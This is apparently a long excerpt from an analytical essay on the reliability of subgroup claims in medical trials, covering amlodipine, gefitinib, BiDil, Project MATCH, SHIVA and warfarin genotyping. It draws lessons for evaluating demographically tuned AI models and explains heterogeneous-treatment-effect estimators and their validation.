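Few subgroup claims have been retested as directly as the one about amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug. The PRAISE trial gave amlodipine or a placebo to 1,153 patients with severe heart failure. According to NEJM Clinician, 63% had ischemic heart failure, which results from poor blood supply to the heart muscle. The rest had nonischemic heart failure, which has other causes.

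*Effect of amlodipine on morbidity and mortality in severe chronic heart failure* reports that, overall, 33% of patients died on amlodipine and 38% on placebo, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.07). The drug made no difference in the ischemic group but cut the risk of death by 46% in the nonischemic group (p < 0.001).

This was a much better claim than most. The researchers had specified only two groups, both in advance, and, as the grant record on Grantome shows, had randomized patients separately within each. The result would have remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for dozens of tests. One weakness was that the claim relied on deaths alone, which were a secondary outcome. On the trial's main outcome, which combined deaths with serious cardiac events, the nonischemic group's result was far less impressive (a 31% reduction, p = 0.04).

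The investigators called for further study rather than recommending the drug on this evidence, and ran a second trial, PRAISE-2, in nonischemic patients. The trial enrolled 1,654 people (Packer, Carson and colleagues, 2013, *Effect of amlodipine on the survival of patients*). When the results were first presented, the death rates were 33.7% on amlodipine and 31.7% on placebo (Relias Media, *CHF drug trials are highlight of ACC 2000*).

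Low power cannot explain this failure. If amlodipine had cut the risk of death by 46%, only about 19% of the treated patients would have died. With about 800 patients in each arm, the trial would almost certainly have detected the resulting 13-point difference. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2.5 points fewer deaths on amlodipine to 6.5 points more, so the drug could still have a small benefit, but not one close to the original estimate. After combining both trials, Packer and colleagues concluded that amlodipine does not help patients with heart failure, whatever its cause.

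### Gefitinib and EGFR mutations

The subgroup claim from IPASS, a lung-cancer trial that reported in 2009, did hold up. Gefitinib blocks EGFR, a protein that signals cells to grow. In some lung cancers, mutations in the EGFR gene keep this signal switched on, and the tumor depends on it. IPASS randomized 1,217 patients in East Asia to gefitinib or chemotherapy. The trial enrolled only patients who had adenocarcinoma, a type of lung cancer, and had smoked little or never, because earlier studies had found that such patients responded unusually well to gefitinib.

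The main measure was the hazard ratio, the rate at which patients died or their cancer progressed on gefitinib, divided by the same rate on chemotherapy. It was 0.74 across the whole trial, a moderate advantage for gefitinib. The researchers could determine mutation status for 437 patients. In the 261 with EGFR mutations the hazard ratio was 0.48, about half the rate on chemotherapy, and in the 176 without them it was 2.85, nearly triple the rate. This is a crossover interaction, and giving everyone gefitinib because it was better on average would have meant giving many patients the wrong drug.

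On a logarithmic scale, the two groups' results differ by about eight standard errors, compared with three for the star signs. No realistic number of extra comparisons would produce a gap of eight standard errors by chance.

Doctors could also test for the EGFR mutations that explained the result. IPASS had selected patients by ancestry, smoking history and tumor type, which are all associated with these mutations, yet about 40% of the tumors with a known test result had no mutation. Among patients with similar traits, doctors could use the test to decide who should receive gefitinib. Most demographic labels in alignment research are more like those traits than like the test, because they are indirect evidence of what a user needs. For example, age may be associated with wanting simpler explanations, but a developer could ask users what they want or measure what they understand.

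Two later Japanese trials that enrolled only patients with EGFR mutations also found that gefitinib held back the cancer for longer than chemotherapy. Fewer trials retested the opposite result in patients without the mutations, since doctors had little reason to give them a drug that seemed to harm them. An Italian trial, TAILOR, compared chemotherapy with erlotinib, a similar drug, in patients without mutations whose first treatment had failed, and chemotherapy did better.

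Even this success depends on the choice of outcome. In IPASS the crossover appeared in the time until the cancer progressed, but overall survival did not differ significantly between the treatments in either group, probably because many patients switched to the other type of treatment after their cancer progressed.

Other cancer drugs show similar patterns. Schandelmaier, Schmitt and colleagues (2020), in *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics*, describe a colorectal cancer trial of panitumumab, which also targets EGFR. Mutations in the RAS genes can keep the growth signal on even when the drug blocks EGFR. The hazard ratio for death was 0.78 in patients without RAS mutations and 1.25 in patients with them, and both results were statistically significant. In a lung cancer trial of afatinib, the hazard ratio was 0.59 for one type of EGFR mutation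 and 1.25 for another. The difference between the two types was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0003), but the confidence interval for the second type was 0.92 to 1.71, so harm in that group was uncertain. Schandelmaier and colleagues criticize both trial reports for describing the worse-off group as showing no response or no effect when the estimates suggested harm.

A subgroup claim can be wrong even when there is a biological argument for it. Before ISIS-2, animal experiments suggested that streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots, would help only if doctors gave it within a few hours of a heart attack. In ISIS-2 the benefit was indeed largest in the first four hours, but the drug also significantly reduced deaths among patients who entered the trial 5 to 24 hours after their pain began, so withholding it from them would have been a mistake.

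### How often trials make subgroup claims

Surveys of ordinary trials give a better idea of how strong the typical subgroup claim is than famous cases do, because people retell the most striking reversals and successes. Sun, Briel and colleagues (2009) note in *Subgroup Analysis of Trials Is Rarely Easy (SATIRE)* that in earlier reviews, 25% to 60% of trials claimed at least one subgroup effect.

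The same group then examined 469 trials from 2007 in *Credibility of claims of subgroup effects in randomised controlled trials* (Sun, Briel and colleagues, 2012). Of these trials, 207 reported subgroup analyses and 64 claimed a subgroup effect on the main outcome. The reviewers scored one claim from each of the 64 against ten credibility criteria, and 54 met four or fewer. Only six had a statistically significant interaction test, and only four had correctly predicted in advance which group would benefit more. Even among the 20 most strongly worded claims, just three met more than five criteria. Claims in the leading journals scored no better than claims elsewhere. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that meeting the criteria makes a claim more likely to be true.

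Practice in cancer research looks no better. *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* (Sherry, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 379 trials with more than 330,000 patients. The typical trial tested nine subgroup effects, and only one trial corrected for multiple testing. Fifty-five trials produced 101 subgroup claims, of which the reviewers rated seven as moderately credible and none as highly credible. Trials that had missed their main goal tested about two more subgroup effects on average than other trials, and their subgroup claims were more likely to lack an interaction test. One would expect this pattern if some researchers look to subgroups to rescue a disappointing trial.

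One of the survey's examples is ARTIST, a stomach cancer trial that found no overall difference between chemotherapy alone and chemotherapy with radiation. Its results suggested that radiation might help patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes, but the researchers had relied on the p-value within that subgroup, without an interaction test. A second trial, ARTIST 2, enrolled such patients and found no difference.

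Retests like ARTIST 2 are unusual. In the survey of 117 claims described earlier, Wallach and colleagues (2017) found only five retests of statistically supported claims, none of which confirmed the claim. A newer survey, *Replication and Impact of Positive Secondary Findings* (Rashedi, Zahedi Tajrishi and colleagues), covered heart and stroke trials published in three leading journals from 2014 to 2019. Of 174 trials that missed their main outcome, 93 reported a positive secondary finding, and in 42 of those at least one such finding came from a subgroup. By the end of 2024, secondary findings from only two trials had led to a new confirmatory trial, while those from 12 had contributed to changes in professional recommendations. These last figures cover all secondary findings, so they don't give a separate rate for subgroup claims.

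### What a failed retest proves

Five retests are too few to show that nearly all subgroup claims are false, even though none of the five confirmed the original claim. If 45% of such claims could be confirmed, five failures in a row would still happen about 5% of the time.

The retests may also have been too small. As noted earlier, a trial may have only 29% power to detect an interaction as large as the overall effect. If each retest had that power, all five would fail 18% of the time even if all five claims were true. Wallach and colleagues also found that the estimated differences shrank in the meta-analyses that retested them. This is expected even for true effects, because significant results from small samples tend to be exaggerated.

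*Three simple rules to ensure reasonably credible subgroup analyses* (2015) uses Bayes's rule to calculate how likely a positive subgroup finding is to be true, given how plausible the claim was before the trial. Suppose that one in ten of the subgroup effects tested is real, that each test has 29% power, and that 5% of the tests of false effects are significant. Out of 1,000 tests, 29 true effects and 45 false ones will be significant, so a significant finding has a 39% chance of being true. If half the effects were real, because researchers tested only those with a well-understood mechanism, that chance would be 85%.

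The same arithmetic shows that a failed retest is stronger evidence against a claim when the retest has more power. Starting from 39%, a failed retest with 29% power lowers the probability only to about a third, while one with 99% power lowers it to less than 1%. PRAISE-2 had the higher power, at least for an effect as large as the original. The failures that Wallach and colleagues counted are harder to interpret without knowing the power of each retest. The record in medicine therefore gives good reason to distrust an unreplicated subgroup claim, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how many such claims are false.

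Rejecting a real benefit can also harm patients. GISSI, an earlier trial of streptokinase, found a clear overall reduction in deaths, but the result was not significant in patients over 65, those with a previous heart attack or those who arrived more than six hours after their pain began. A doctor who concluded from these results that the drug did not work in those groups would have withheld it from many patients. ISIS-2 later found significant benefits in patients with a previous heart attack and in those who arrived late. The ISIS-2 Collaborative Group estimated that giving streptokinase to patients it could not help might cause one or two unnecessary deaths per thousand, while withholding streptokinase and aspirin from patients they could help might lead to about 50.

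Those numbers favor treating everyone because both drugs had large proven benefits and few serious harms. Personalized models have no such general ratio. If a developer wrongly rejects a model tuned to older users, those users miss any improvement it would have brought, but if the developer wrongly adopts it, they may get worse answers than everyone else. Which mistake is worse depends on how good the single model already is for that group, which a study can measure only if it includes enough of the group's members. The trials behind the FDA's men-only wording included too few women to establish whether the drug helped them.

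## Medical trials that tested the matching itself

Most of the subgroup claims in the previous section came from trials that tested a treatment and looked at subgroups secondarily. Other trials were designed around a marker, which is a characteristic that is supposed to show who benefits, such as a gene variant, a tumor mutation or a patient's race.

*Validation of biomarkers to predict response to immunotherapy in cancer* describes three basic trial designs. In an enrichment trial, researchers enroll only patients who have the biomarker and randomize them between a new treatment and a control. In a stratified trial, they enroll patients with and without the biomarker and randomize each group between the same treatments. In a strategy trial, they randomize patients between two ways of choosing a treatment, only one of which uses the biomarker.

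### What each design measures

The worked example from the first section shows how much the results of these designs can differ. Group A scored 60 with the pooled model, 66 with the A-tuned model and 68 with the B-tuned model. Group B scored 60, 63 and 70 with the same models. The table gives the result of each design, assuming the groups are equal in size and the trials are large enough to remove chance error.

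| Design | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | A-tuned against pooled, in group A only | +6 |
| Stratified | All three models in both groups | Matching gain of −1 |
| Strategy, against usual care | Matched models against pooled for everyone | +8 |
| Strategy, against random assignment | Matched models against a coin flip between the two tuned models | +1.25 |

The enrichment trial correctly finds that group A gains 6 points from its own model. But nobody from group B takes part, so the trial cannot show that group B would gain 3 points from the same model. With another pair of groups, the excluded group might gain as much as the included group, or lose points. *Latest Developments in “Adaptive Enrichment” Clinical Trial Designs in Oncology* likewise notes that a cancer trial that excludes patients without a marker cannot show how well the marker predicts benefit.

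Researchers still use enrichment because it can greatly reduce the number of patients a trial needs. If a quarter of patients have the marker and the drug does nothing for the rest, the average effect in an unselected trial is a quarter as large, so that trial has to randomize 16 times as many people. *Genomic Biomarkers for Personalized Medicine* considers the design appropriate when there is compelling biological evidence that patients without the marker will not benefit. Its example is trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug. The developers enrolled only patients whose tumors expressed the drug's target, the protein HER2.

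A stratified trial estimates the result of every treatment in every group, which is enough to calculate both the interaction and the matching gain. It can also show whether a marker identifies patients who benefit from a particular treatment or patients who do well on any treatment. *Predictors of Benefit from Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Urothelial Carcinoma* calls the first kind of marker predictive and the second prognostic, and says that establishing a marker as predictive requires a randomized comparison, measurement of the marker in both arms, and a test of the interaction. *Immune monitoring technology primer* notes that the stratified design gives the most complete information about a marker but tends to be the most expensive.

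The strategy trial was long considered the gold standard, according to *Overview of a chemoresponse assay in ovarian cancer*, because it imitates what would happen in clinical practice. Its result, however, combines two quantities:

matched − usual care = (matched − best single option) + (best single option − usual care)

In the example this is 68 − 60 = (68 − 69) + (69 − 60), or 8 = −1 + 9. All of the gain comes from the B-tuned model being better than the pooled one for everybody, but the trial estimates only the total of 8, so a reader could easily credit the matching.

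One variant uses the same treatments in both arms. *Biomarker-Based Targeting of the Androgen-Androgen Receptor Axis in Advanced Prostate Cancer* describes a strategy trial in which patients in the comparison arm receive one of the two treatments at random. This removes the advantage of having better treatments. But with two equal groups and an equal chance of receiving either treatment, the difference between the arms is a quarter of the interaction, so it is as poor a measure of the matching gain as the interaction is.

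### BiDil: a trial in one group

BiDil combines two older generic drugs, hydralazine and isosorbide dinitrate, which widen the blood vessels. The first large trial of the combination, V-HeFT I, randomized 642 heart failure patients at US Veterans Affairs hospitals between 1980 and 1985. *Medical Management and Device-Based Therapies in Chronic Heart Failure* reports that 38.7% died on the combination, 44.0% on placebo and 49.7% on another drug, prazosin, but the differences were not statistically significant. A second trial compared the combination with enalapril, an ACE inhibitor. *Is pharmacogenetics being racialized?* recounts that after two years 25% of patients on the combination had died, compared with 18% on enalapril, and that ACE inhibitors became the standard treatment.

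A retrospective analysis of V-HeFT I suggested that the combination improved survival among Black patients. The A-HeFT trial tested that finding between 2001 and 2004 in 1,050 patients who identified as Black. All continued their standard drugs, and half added the combination while the other half added a placebo. The primary outcome was a score that combined death, first hospitalization for heart failure and change in quality of life, according to *Hypertension Management in the High Cardiovascular Risk Population*. The investigators stopped the trial early because 10.2% of the placebo group had died, compared with 6.2% of the treated group (p = 0.02). In 2005 the FDA approved BiDil only for patients who identify as Black, the first time it had approved a drug for a single racial group.

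A-HeFT is a much better basis for treatment than the retrospective analysis that led to it, because it was a randomized test of a claim the investigators had stated beforehand, and the claim held up. Based on the published percentages, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in deaths is about 0.7 to 7.3 percentage points, though trials that stop early for benefit, as A-HeFT did, tend to overestimate the benefit.

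The approval also relied on race being a good way to decide who should get the drug, which A-HeFT did not test. *Heart Failure Medical Therapy* notes that nobody has replicated the results in a wider population. Patients who are not Black might benefit as much, a little or not at all. In V-HeFT I, which enrolled patients of any race, the death rate was 5.3 percentage points lower with the combination than with placebo, so the earlier evidence did not rule out a benefit for other patients. If the drug prevented four deaths per hundred among Black patients and none among others, researchers would have needed about 4,200 patients, half of them not Black, to detect that difference with the same power that A-HeFT had to detect the benefit.

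Critics also object to using race as a proxy. Race does not itself change how a blood vessel responds to a drug, so it must stand in for something else. *How to Optimize Goal-Directed Medical Therapy (GDMT) in Patients with Heart Failure* mentions differences in nitric oxide signaling as a suggested explanation, but race is an imprecise guide to any such difference. Asiimwe and Pirmohamed (2022), in *Ethnic Diversity and Warfarin Pharmacogenomics*, point out that some Americans who identify as African American have almost no African ancestry, and argue that doctors should not treat racial categories as biological differences. *Cardiologists' Perspectives on Race-Based Drug Labels and Prescribing* adds that the meaning of these categories changes over time.

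Doctors have good reason to prescribe BiDil to Black patients, because they have to treat patients with the information they have. A-HeFT's investigators had no test comparable to the EGFR mutation test, and the 2022 US guidelines give this drug combination their strongest recommendation for Black patients. None of this justifies withholding it from other patients, because A-HeFT did not test it in them.

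### Project MATCH: two dozen predictions

Project MATCH tested whether it helps to match people with alcohol problems to particular therapies. According to *Research Refines Alcoholism Treatment Options*, the trial randomized 1,726 clients to one of three therapies. Cognitive behavioral therapy taught skills for coping with urges and refusing drinks. Motivational enhancement therapy used feedback about clients' drinking to build their commitment to change. Twelve-step facilitation followed the principles of Alcoholics Anonymous.

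The project consisted of two parallel trials. *Alcoholism Treatment in the United States* explains that one enrolled outpatients and the other enrolled people who had just finished inpatient or day-hospital treatment, and that researchers randomized clients within each trial, regardless of gender, motivation or severity of drinking. They could therefore compare all three therapies both inside and outside any subgroup defined by one of these characteristics, as in a stratified trial.

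The investigators, leading researchers in the field, wrote down two dozen predictions about which clients would do best in which therapy. According to *Is treatment outcome improved if patients match themselves to treatment options?*, these covered nearly every matching effect that earlier trials had reported. Most of the primary predictions failed in the early follow-up, and the paper calls the outcome "stunning".

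Defenders of the project dispute that it found no matching effects. *Are Alcoholism Treatments Effective?*, a response to a critical reanalysis, reports that some large predicted effects appeared, either among hypotheses the investigators had classed as secondary or at the three-year follow-up. Angry patients, for instance, did better in motivational enhancement therapy. *Motivation for Change and Alcoholism Treatment* reports that outpatients with little motivation at the start were abstinent on about 10% more days in the last month of the first year if they had received motivational enhancement rather than cognitive behavioral therapy.

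These effects are weaker evidence than they would be if the project had tested only those predictions. If all two dozen predictions were false, testing each one once would still produce about one significant result, and the project's two samples, two main outcomes and several follow-ups gave more chances for false positives. The motivation result also compares only two of the three therapies. On a separate measure, the share of patients who stayed completely abstinent was about 10 percentage points higher with twelve-step facilitation than with either of the other therapies throughout the three years. A developer of a matching rule would have to show that unmotivated clients do better with motivational enhancement than with twelve-step facilitation, on an outcome chosen in advance.

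Another possible defense is that the therapies were too alike for matching to matter. *Are alcoholism treatments effective?*, the critical reanalysis, notes that the project's designers chose the therapies partly for their distinctiveness. All three produced lasting reductions in drinking, and none was much better than another on the main outcomes. Matching could still help despite these similar averages, since each therapy could be best for a different third of the clients. But the failed predictions suggest that the therapies also had similar effects within most types of client.

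Project MATCH could have missed modest effects. For a characteristic that split clients evenly, a comparison of two therapies across both samples had 80% power to detect an interaction of about a third of a standard deviation. Within one sample, the interaction had to be larger for the same power. The project is therefore good evidence against the large matching effects that experts expected, but not against small ones.

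### SHIVA: an algorithm for choosing cancer drugs

The SHIVA trial tested a whole system for matching drugs to tumors. Oncologists had developed many drugs that target particular molecular changes, usually for tumors in one part of the body. According to *Bioinformatics for precision medicine in oncology*, the investigators wanted to show that choosing such drugs by a tumor's molecular profile would help patients wherever the tumor had started. Their algorithm covered three signaling pathways and used some markers that clinical studies had validated and others that had only preclinical support.

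Eight French centers enrolled 741 patients whose cancers had stopped responding to standard treatment, but only 195 were randomized, according to *Treatment According to Molecular Profiling in Relapsed/Refractory Cancer Patients*. The 99 patients in the matched arm received the drug that an algorithm assigned to their tumor's profile, and the 96 in the control arm received the treatment their physician chose. The median time before the cancer progressed was 2.3 months in the matched arm and 2.0 months in the control arm (hazard ratio 0.88, 95% interval 0.65 to 1.19, p = 0.41).

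Patients whose cancer progressed could switch to the other arm's treatment, and 95 did. A later analysis divided each patient's time without progression on the second treatment by their time on the first. This ratio exceeded 1.3 in 37% of those who switched from physician's choice to a matched drug and 61% of those who switched the other way.

*Clinical trial design in the era of precision medicine* gives the main objections to SHIVA's negative result. Many of the matches had little biological rationale, and about 80% of patients in the matched arm received either a hormonal drug alone or a drug aimed at the PI3K pathway. On this view, SHIVA tested poor markers and weak drugs, and a better matching algorithm might have succeeded.

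Both replies are reasonable, and SHIVA's result cannot settle them because the matched arm differed from the control arm both in the kind of drug and in how doctors chose it. Matching might have been useless, or it might have picked the best targeted drug for each tumor when all of those drugs were too weak to beat chemotherapy. A positive result would have been just as ambiguous, because the targeted drugs might have been better for everyone. To separate the effect of matching from the effect of the drugs, the investigators would have needed an arm that received the same targeted drugs without regard to tumor profile, but few patients would accept being assigned to it.

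du Rusquec, Dupain and colleagues (2026), in *SHIVA02 Trial*, report that most randomized trials of this kind, across tumor types, have also been negative. They offer several explanations: the same mutation can matter in one cancer and not in another, new drugs quickly make a matching algorithm out of date, and in one trial, patients assigned to standard treatment may have dropped out to get a targeted drug elsewhere.

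SHIVA02 instead used patients as their own controls. Each patient received a treatment of their physician's choice until the cancer progressed, then a matched drug if one was available. The trial began with drugs aimed at the RAF/MEK pathway, which had shown the most promise in the first SHIVA trial, where the median time to progression was 3.7 months with these drugs and 2.0 months in the control group (p = 0.19). The investigators later added other pathways, but only 34 of 263 patients received a matched drug, and the trial ended early. The median time to progression was 2.1 months on the first treatment and 2.0 months on the matched drug.

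du Rusquec and colleagues conclude that 32% of these patients benefited, because they went at least 1.3 times as long without progression on the matched drug. That conclusion is too generous. If the two treatments worked equally well and the cancer had the same constant risk of progressing on each, 43% of patients would exceed that ratio by chance. The trial's own primary threshold was a ratio of 1.5. Only 24% of patients exceeded it, compared with the 40% that the protocol required for success.

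### COAG: genes and warfarin doses

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but too low a dose leaves the patient at risk of clots and too high a dose can cause serious bleeding. The right dose ranges from 0.5 to 60 mg a day, depending on the patient. Doctors adjust it using the international normalized ratio (INR), a measure of how slowly the blood clots, and usually aim for a value between 2 and 3. Variants of two genes, CYP2C9 and VKORC1, explain much of the difference in dose between patients, which made warfarin a leading test case for personalized medicine.

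*A Pharmacogenetic versus a Clinical Algorithm for Warfarin Dosing* (Kimmel, French and colleagues, 2013) reports on COAG, a trial with 1,015 patients at 18 US centers. For the first five days, an algorithm set each patient's warfarin dose. In one arm, it used genes and clinical information such as age, body size and race, and in the other it used only the clinical information. Neither patients nor their doctors knew the dose for the first four weeks.

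COAG was a strategy trial, but it avoided SHIVA's main problem. Both arms received the same drug and used an algorithm, so the comparison isolated the added value of the genetic information. The trial found no added value, as patients spent 45.2% of the time in the target INR range with genotype-guided dosing and 45.4% with clinical dosing (95% interval for the difference, −3.4 to 3.1 points). Clotting control did not improve even though the genetic algorithm predicted patients' eventual doses fairly well, with the initial version explaining 48% of the variation between them and the revised version 69%.

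A defender of matching could reply that the arms barely differed. Many patients receive about the same dose from either algorithm, and they dilute the average effect. French, Joo and colleagues (2010), in *Statistical design of personalized medicine interventions*, had planned for this. They assumed that genotyping would make no difference to 40% of patients and would raise time in range by 9.15 points in the other 60%, which gives

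0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 9.15 = 5.49 points overall

An effect 0.6 times as large needs 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many patients. To also test the undiluted effect, the investigators set aside part of their significance threshold for patients whose two predicted doses differed by at least 1 mg a day. In those 392 patients, time in range was 1.1 percentage points lower with genotyping (95% interval −6.2 to 4.0). This interval rules out the 9-point gain the plan had assumed, so too little difference between the predicted doses cannot explain the result.

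### Worse control in Black patients

The overall average combined opposite results in two groups, which cancel almost exactly when weighted by group size. Among 255 Black patients, time in range was 35.2% with genotype-guided dosing and 43.5% with clinical dosing, an adjusted loss of 8.3 points (95% interval 2.0 to 15.0). Among the other 700 patients, it was 48.8% with genotype-guided dosing and 46.1% with clinical dosing, an adjusted gain of 2.8 points that was not statistically significant.

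This subgroup finding is more credible than most. The investigators specified the comparison in advance, randomized Black and non-Black patients separately, and expected a difference. The interaction test gave p = 0.003, which remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for the four subgroup comparisons in the main analysis. Kimmel and colleagues still acknowledge that the finding could be due to chance.

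The algorithm's choice of genetic variants may explain this result. It used two variants of CYP2C9, \*2 and \*3, that are fairly common in people of European ancestry and rare in people of African ancestry. It left out other variants that lower the required dose, including \*5, \*6, \*8 and \*11, which occur mainly in people of African ancestry. It also left out rs12777823, a nearby variant that affects the dose only in people of African ancestry. A Black patient with one of the missing variants could therefore receive the dose meant for someone with no variant.

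*Poor warfarin dose prediction with pharmacogenetic algorithms* (Drozda, Wong and colleagues, 2015) checked this in 274 African Americans taking warfarin. An algorithm from the same family as COAG's overestimated the dose by a median of 2.2 mg a day in carriers of a CYP2C9 variant, and by 1.2 to 2.0 mg in carriers of rs12777823. Adding the missing variants improved the predictions. This fits COAG, where Black patients in the genotype-guided arm were more likely to have an INR above the target range. But the study measured errors in predicted doses, and COAG showed that better dose predictions don't always improve a patient's INR control.

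### Why EU-PACT found a benefit

The European EU-PACT trial, published at the same time as COAG, reached the opposite conclusion. Pirmohamed, Burnside and colleagues (2013), in *A randomized trial of genotype-guided dosing of warfarin*, randomized 455 patients. Over 12 weeks, patients spent 67.4% of the time in the target range with genotype-guided dosing and 60.3% with standard dosing, an adjusted gain of 7.0 percentage points (95% interval 3.3 to 10.6). The genotype-guided group reached the target range in a median of 21 days, compared with 29 days for the standard group.

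Kimmel (2015) stresses in *Warfarin pharmacogenomics* that COAG tested what genes add to clinical information, whereas EU-PACT tested both together against a relatively fixed starting dose. EU-PACT's control group received a standard three-day loading dose, so a doctor might have obtained part of the 7-point gain just by taking age and weight into account.

EU-PACT's patients were also almost all white, and the two trials' results conflict much less when COAG's Black patients are left out to make the groups more similar. The estimates are then 2.8 points for COAG and 7.0 for EU-PACT, a difference that is not significant (p = 0.12). With all patients included, the estimates are −0.2 and 7.0, a significant difference (p = 0.004).

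A third trial, GIFT, like COAG, compared dosing based on clinical information with dosing that also used genes. Gage, Bass and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of genotype-guided warfarin dosing on clinical events and anticoagulation control*, randomized 1,650 people aged 65 or older who were having a hip or knee replaced, 91% of whom were white. Major bleeding, a blood clot, an INR of 4 or more, or death occurred in 10.8% of the genotype-guided arm and 14.7% of the other (p = 0.02), although high INR readings accounted for most of the difference. Asiimwe and Pirmohamed report that genotype-guided dosing raised time in range by 3.4 points overall and by 3.7 points among non-Black patients.

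GIFT's gain is close to COAG's estimate for non-Black patients and about half of EU-PACT's. Genetic information therefore probably improves warfarin dosing for the populations in which researchers developed the algorithms, but by less than EU-PACT alone would suggest. The benefit may also depend on the drug. *A Randomized Trial of Genotype-Guided Dosing of Acenocoumarol and Phenprocoumon* (2013) tested two related drugs and found a gain of about 5 points in the first four weeks, but no gain over the full 12 weeks.

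The obvious remedy for Black patients is an algorithm that includes the missing variants. Researchers have developed algorithms for African American, Indian and Chinese patients, but *Warfarin*, a review sympathetic to genotyping, notes that nobody had tested them in clinical trials. Asiimwe and Pirmohamed counted only 416 Black patients among the 10,046 in randomized trials of genotype-guided warfarin dosing by July 2021.

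The *Clinical Pharmacogenetics Implementation Consortium (CPIC) Guideline for Pharmacogenetics-Guided Warfarin Dosing* (2017) nonetheless added rs12777823 and separate recommendations by ancestry. Those recommendations may suit some Black patients better than others. *Machine Learning for Prediction of Stable Warfarin Dose* studied Latinos in the United States and Latin Americans, and found signs that Black patients in these populations could receive too much warfarin if doctors ignored their genes, possibly because they have less African ancestry than the Black patients in COAG. The samples were small, so this finding also needs to be tested in a trial.

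## Statistical estimators of who benefits

The trials in the previous section tested matching rules written in advance. Statisticians have also developed methods that search trial data for the characteristics of people who benefit most. These methods can consider dozens of characteristics at once, so they easily pick up patterns that are due to chance. Researchers therefore have to check the predictions on data that weren't used to make them.

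### The effect nobody observes

Suppose a study randomly gives students either a tuned or a pooled tutor model for a term and then tests them. Each student has two potential scores, Y(1) with the tuned model and Y(0) with the pooled one. The study records only one of them, so the tuned model's effect on that student stays unknown. *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry* (Sverdrup, Petukhova and Wager, 2024) gives the example of two patients who both end up sick. One was treated and would have been sick either way, while the other was untreated and would have recovered with treatment.

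Researchers therefore estimate the average effect among people who share the same characteristics, called the conditional average treatment effect (CATE):

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

X stands for the covariates, which are characteristics measured before the study assigns anyone to a model. Random assignment makes students with the same covariates comparable, so τ(x) is the difference between their average scores with the two models. If age group is the only covariate, this is an ordinary subgroup comparison. But 15 yes-or-no covariates produce 32,768 possible profiles, and few profiles will contain even one student from each arm, so an estimator has to use data from students with similar profiles.

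The estimators below are for outcomes that a person can have only once, such as what they learned in a term, rather than for side-by-side ratings.

### Four estimators

The simplest approach, called a T-learner, fits two separate models of students' scores. One, μ̂(x, 1), is trained on students who had the tuned tutor, and the other, μ̂(x, 0), on students who had the pooled tutor. The estimated benefit of tuning is the first model's prediction minus the second's. The T-learner's weakness is that each model is trained to predict scores rather than the difference between them. If the first model overestimates young students' scores by 2 points and the second underestimates them by 2, the T-learner will overstate their benefit by 4 points.

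The doubly robust pseudo-outcome corrects such errors using each student's actual score. Xu and Yadlowsky (2022), in *Calibration Error for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, write it for a randomized trial as

Γ = μ̂(X, 1) − μ̂(X, 0) + [(W − π) / (π(1 − π))] × (Y − μ̂(X, W))

W is 1 for students with the tuned model and 0 for students with the pooled model, and π is the probability of getting the tuned model. The first two terms are the T-learner's prediction. The last bracket is the student's score Y minus the predicted score for the model they used. When π is one half, the multiplier in front of the bracket is +2 for the tuned arm and −2 for the pooled arm.

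Suppose two similar students are each predicted to score 70 with the tuned model and 65 with the pooled one. The student who used the tuned model scores 74, so Γ = 5 + 2 × 4 = 13. The student who used the pooled model scores 68, so Γ = 5 − 2 × 3 = −1. Neither number is a believable effect for one student, but their average, 6, equals the difference between the two actual scores. A researcher can estimate τ(x) by predicting Γ from the covariates, a method called the DR-learner. In observational data, Γ is approximately right on average if either the outcome predictions or the assignment probabilities are accurate, so it is called doubly robust. In a randomized trial, the researcher knows π, so poor outcome predictions add noise but no bias.

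The R-learner estimates the effect from what is left over after predicting each student's score. In the version given by Athey and Wager (2019), in *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests*, the researcher looks for the function τ that minimizes

Σ [(Y − m̂(X)) − τ(X)(W − π)]² + penalty

Here m̂(X) is the student's predicted score, ignoring which model they used, and the penalty discourages complicated functions. If students are equally likely to get either model, W − π is +½ or −½, so an effect of 4 points would put students with the tuned model 2 points above their predicted score and the rest 2 points below. The method works well when effects follow a simpler pattern than scores, for example when nearly everything about a student helps predict their score but only one or two characteristics change how much the tuned model helps.

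A causal forest combines thousands of decision trees. Each tree divides people into two sets using the covariate and cut point, such as age 25, that make the estimated effects in the two sets differ most, and then divides each set again. To predict the effect for a new student, the forest weights each trial participant by how often the participant and the student fall into the same final set, and compares the two arms using those weights.

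Because a tree chooses splits where effects look different, estimates from the same data would exaggerate the differences. An honest tree uses one part of the data to choose the splits and another to estimate the effects. Cross-fitting applies the same principle to the whole analysis. The researcher divides participants into, for example, ten parts and predicts effects in each part using a model trained on the other nine. If one person contributes many judgments, all of them should go into the same part. Athey and Wager do the same with students from the same school.

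### Checking the predictions

All these methods can predict effects that vary widely between people even when the true effect is the same for everyone. In *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017) train an estimator of any kind on half of the data and use the other half to test a few broad features of its predictions, without assuming that the predictions are right.

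Their best-linear-predictor test fits this regression to the held-out half, where S is the predicted effect and S̄ its average:

Y = baseline terms + β₁(W − π) + β₂(W − π)(S − S̄) + error

β₁ is the average effect. β₂ equals Cov(τ(X), S)/Var(S), the amount by which the true effect rises, on average, for each one-point rise in the predicted effect. A slope of 1 means that predicted differences are the right size, and a slope of 0.5 means that real differences are half as large. The slope is 0 if the predictions are noise or if there are no real differences to predict.

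A second check, sorted group effects, ranks the held-out people by predicted effect, divides the ranking into groups, and measures the actual difference between the arms in each group. In the following invented example, 4,000 students are split evenly between the two models, and test scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Each quarter of the ranking has 500 students per arm, so each measured effect has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

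| Students ranked by predicted effect | Average predicted effect | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −4 | 2.6 |
| Second quarter | 1 | 3.9 |
| Third quarter | 5 | 2.2 |
| Highest quarter | 10 | 3.7 |

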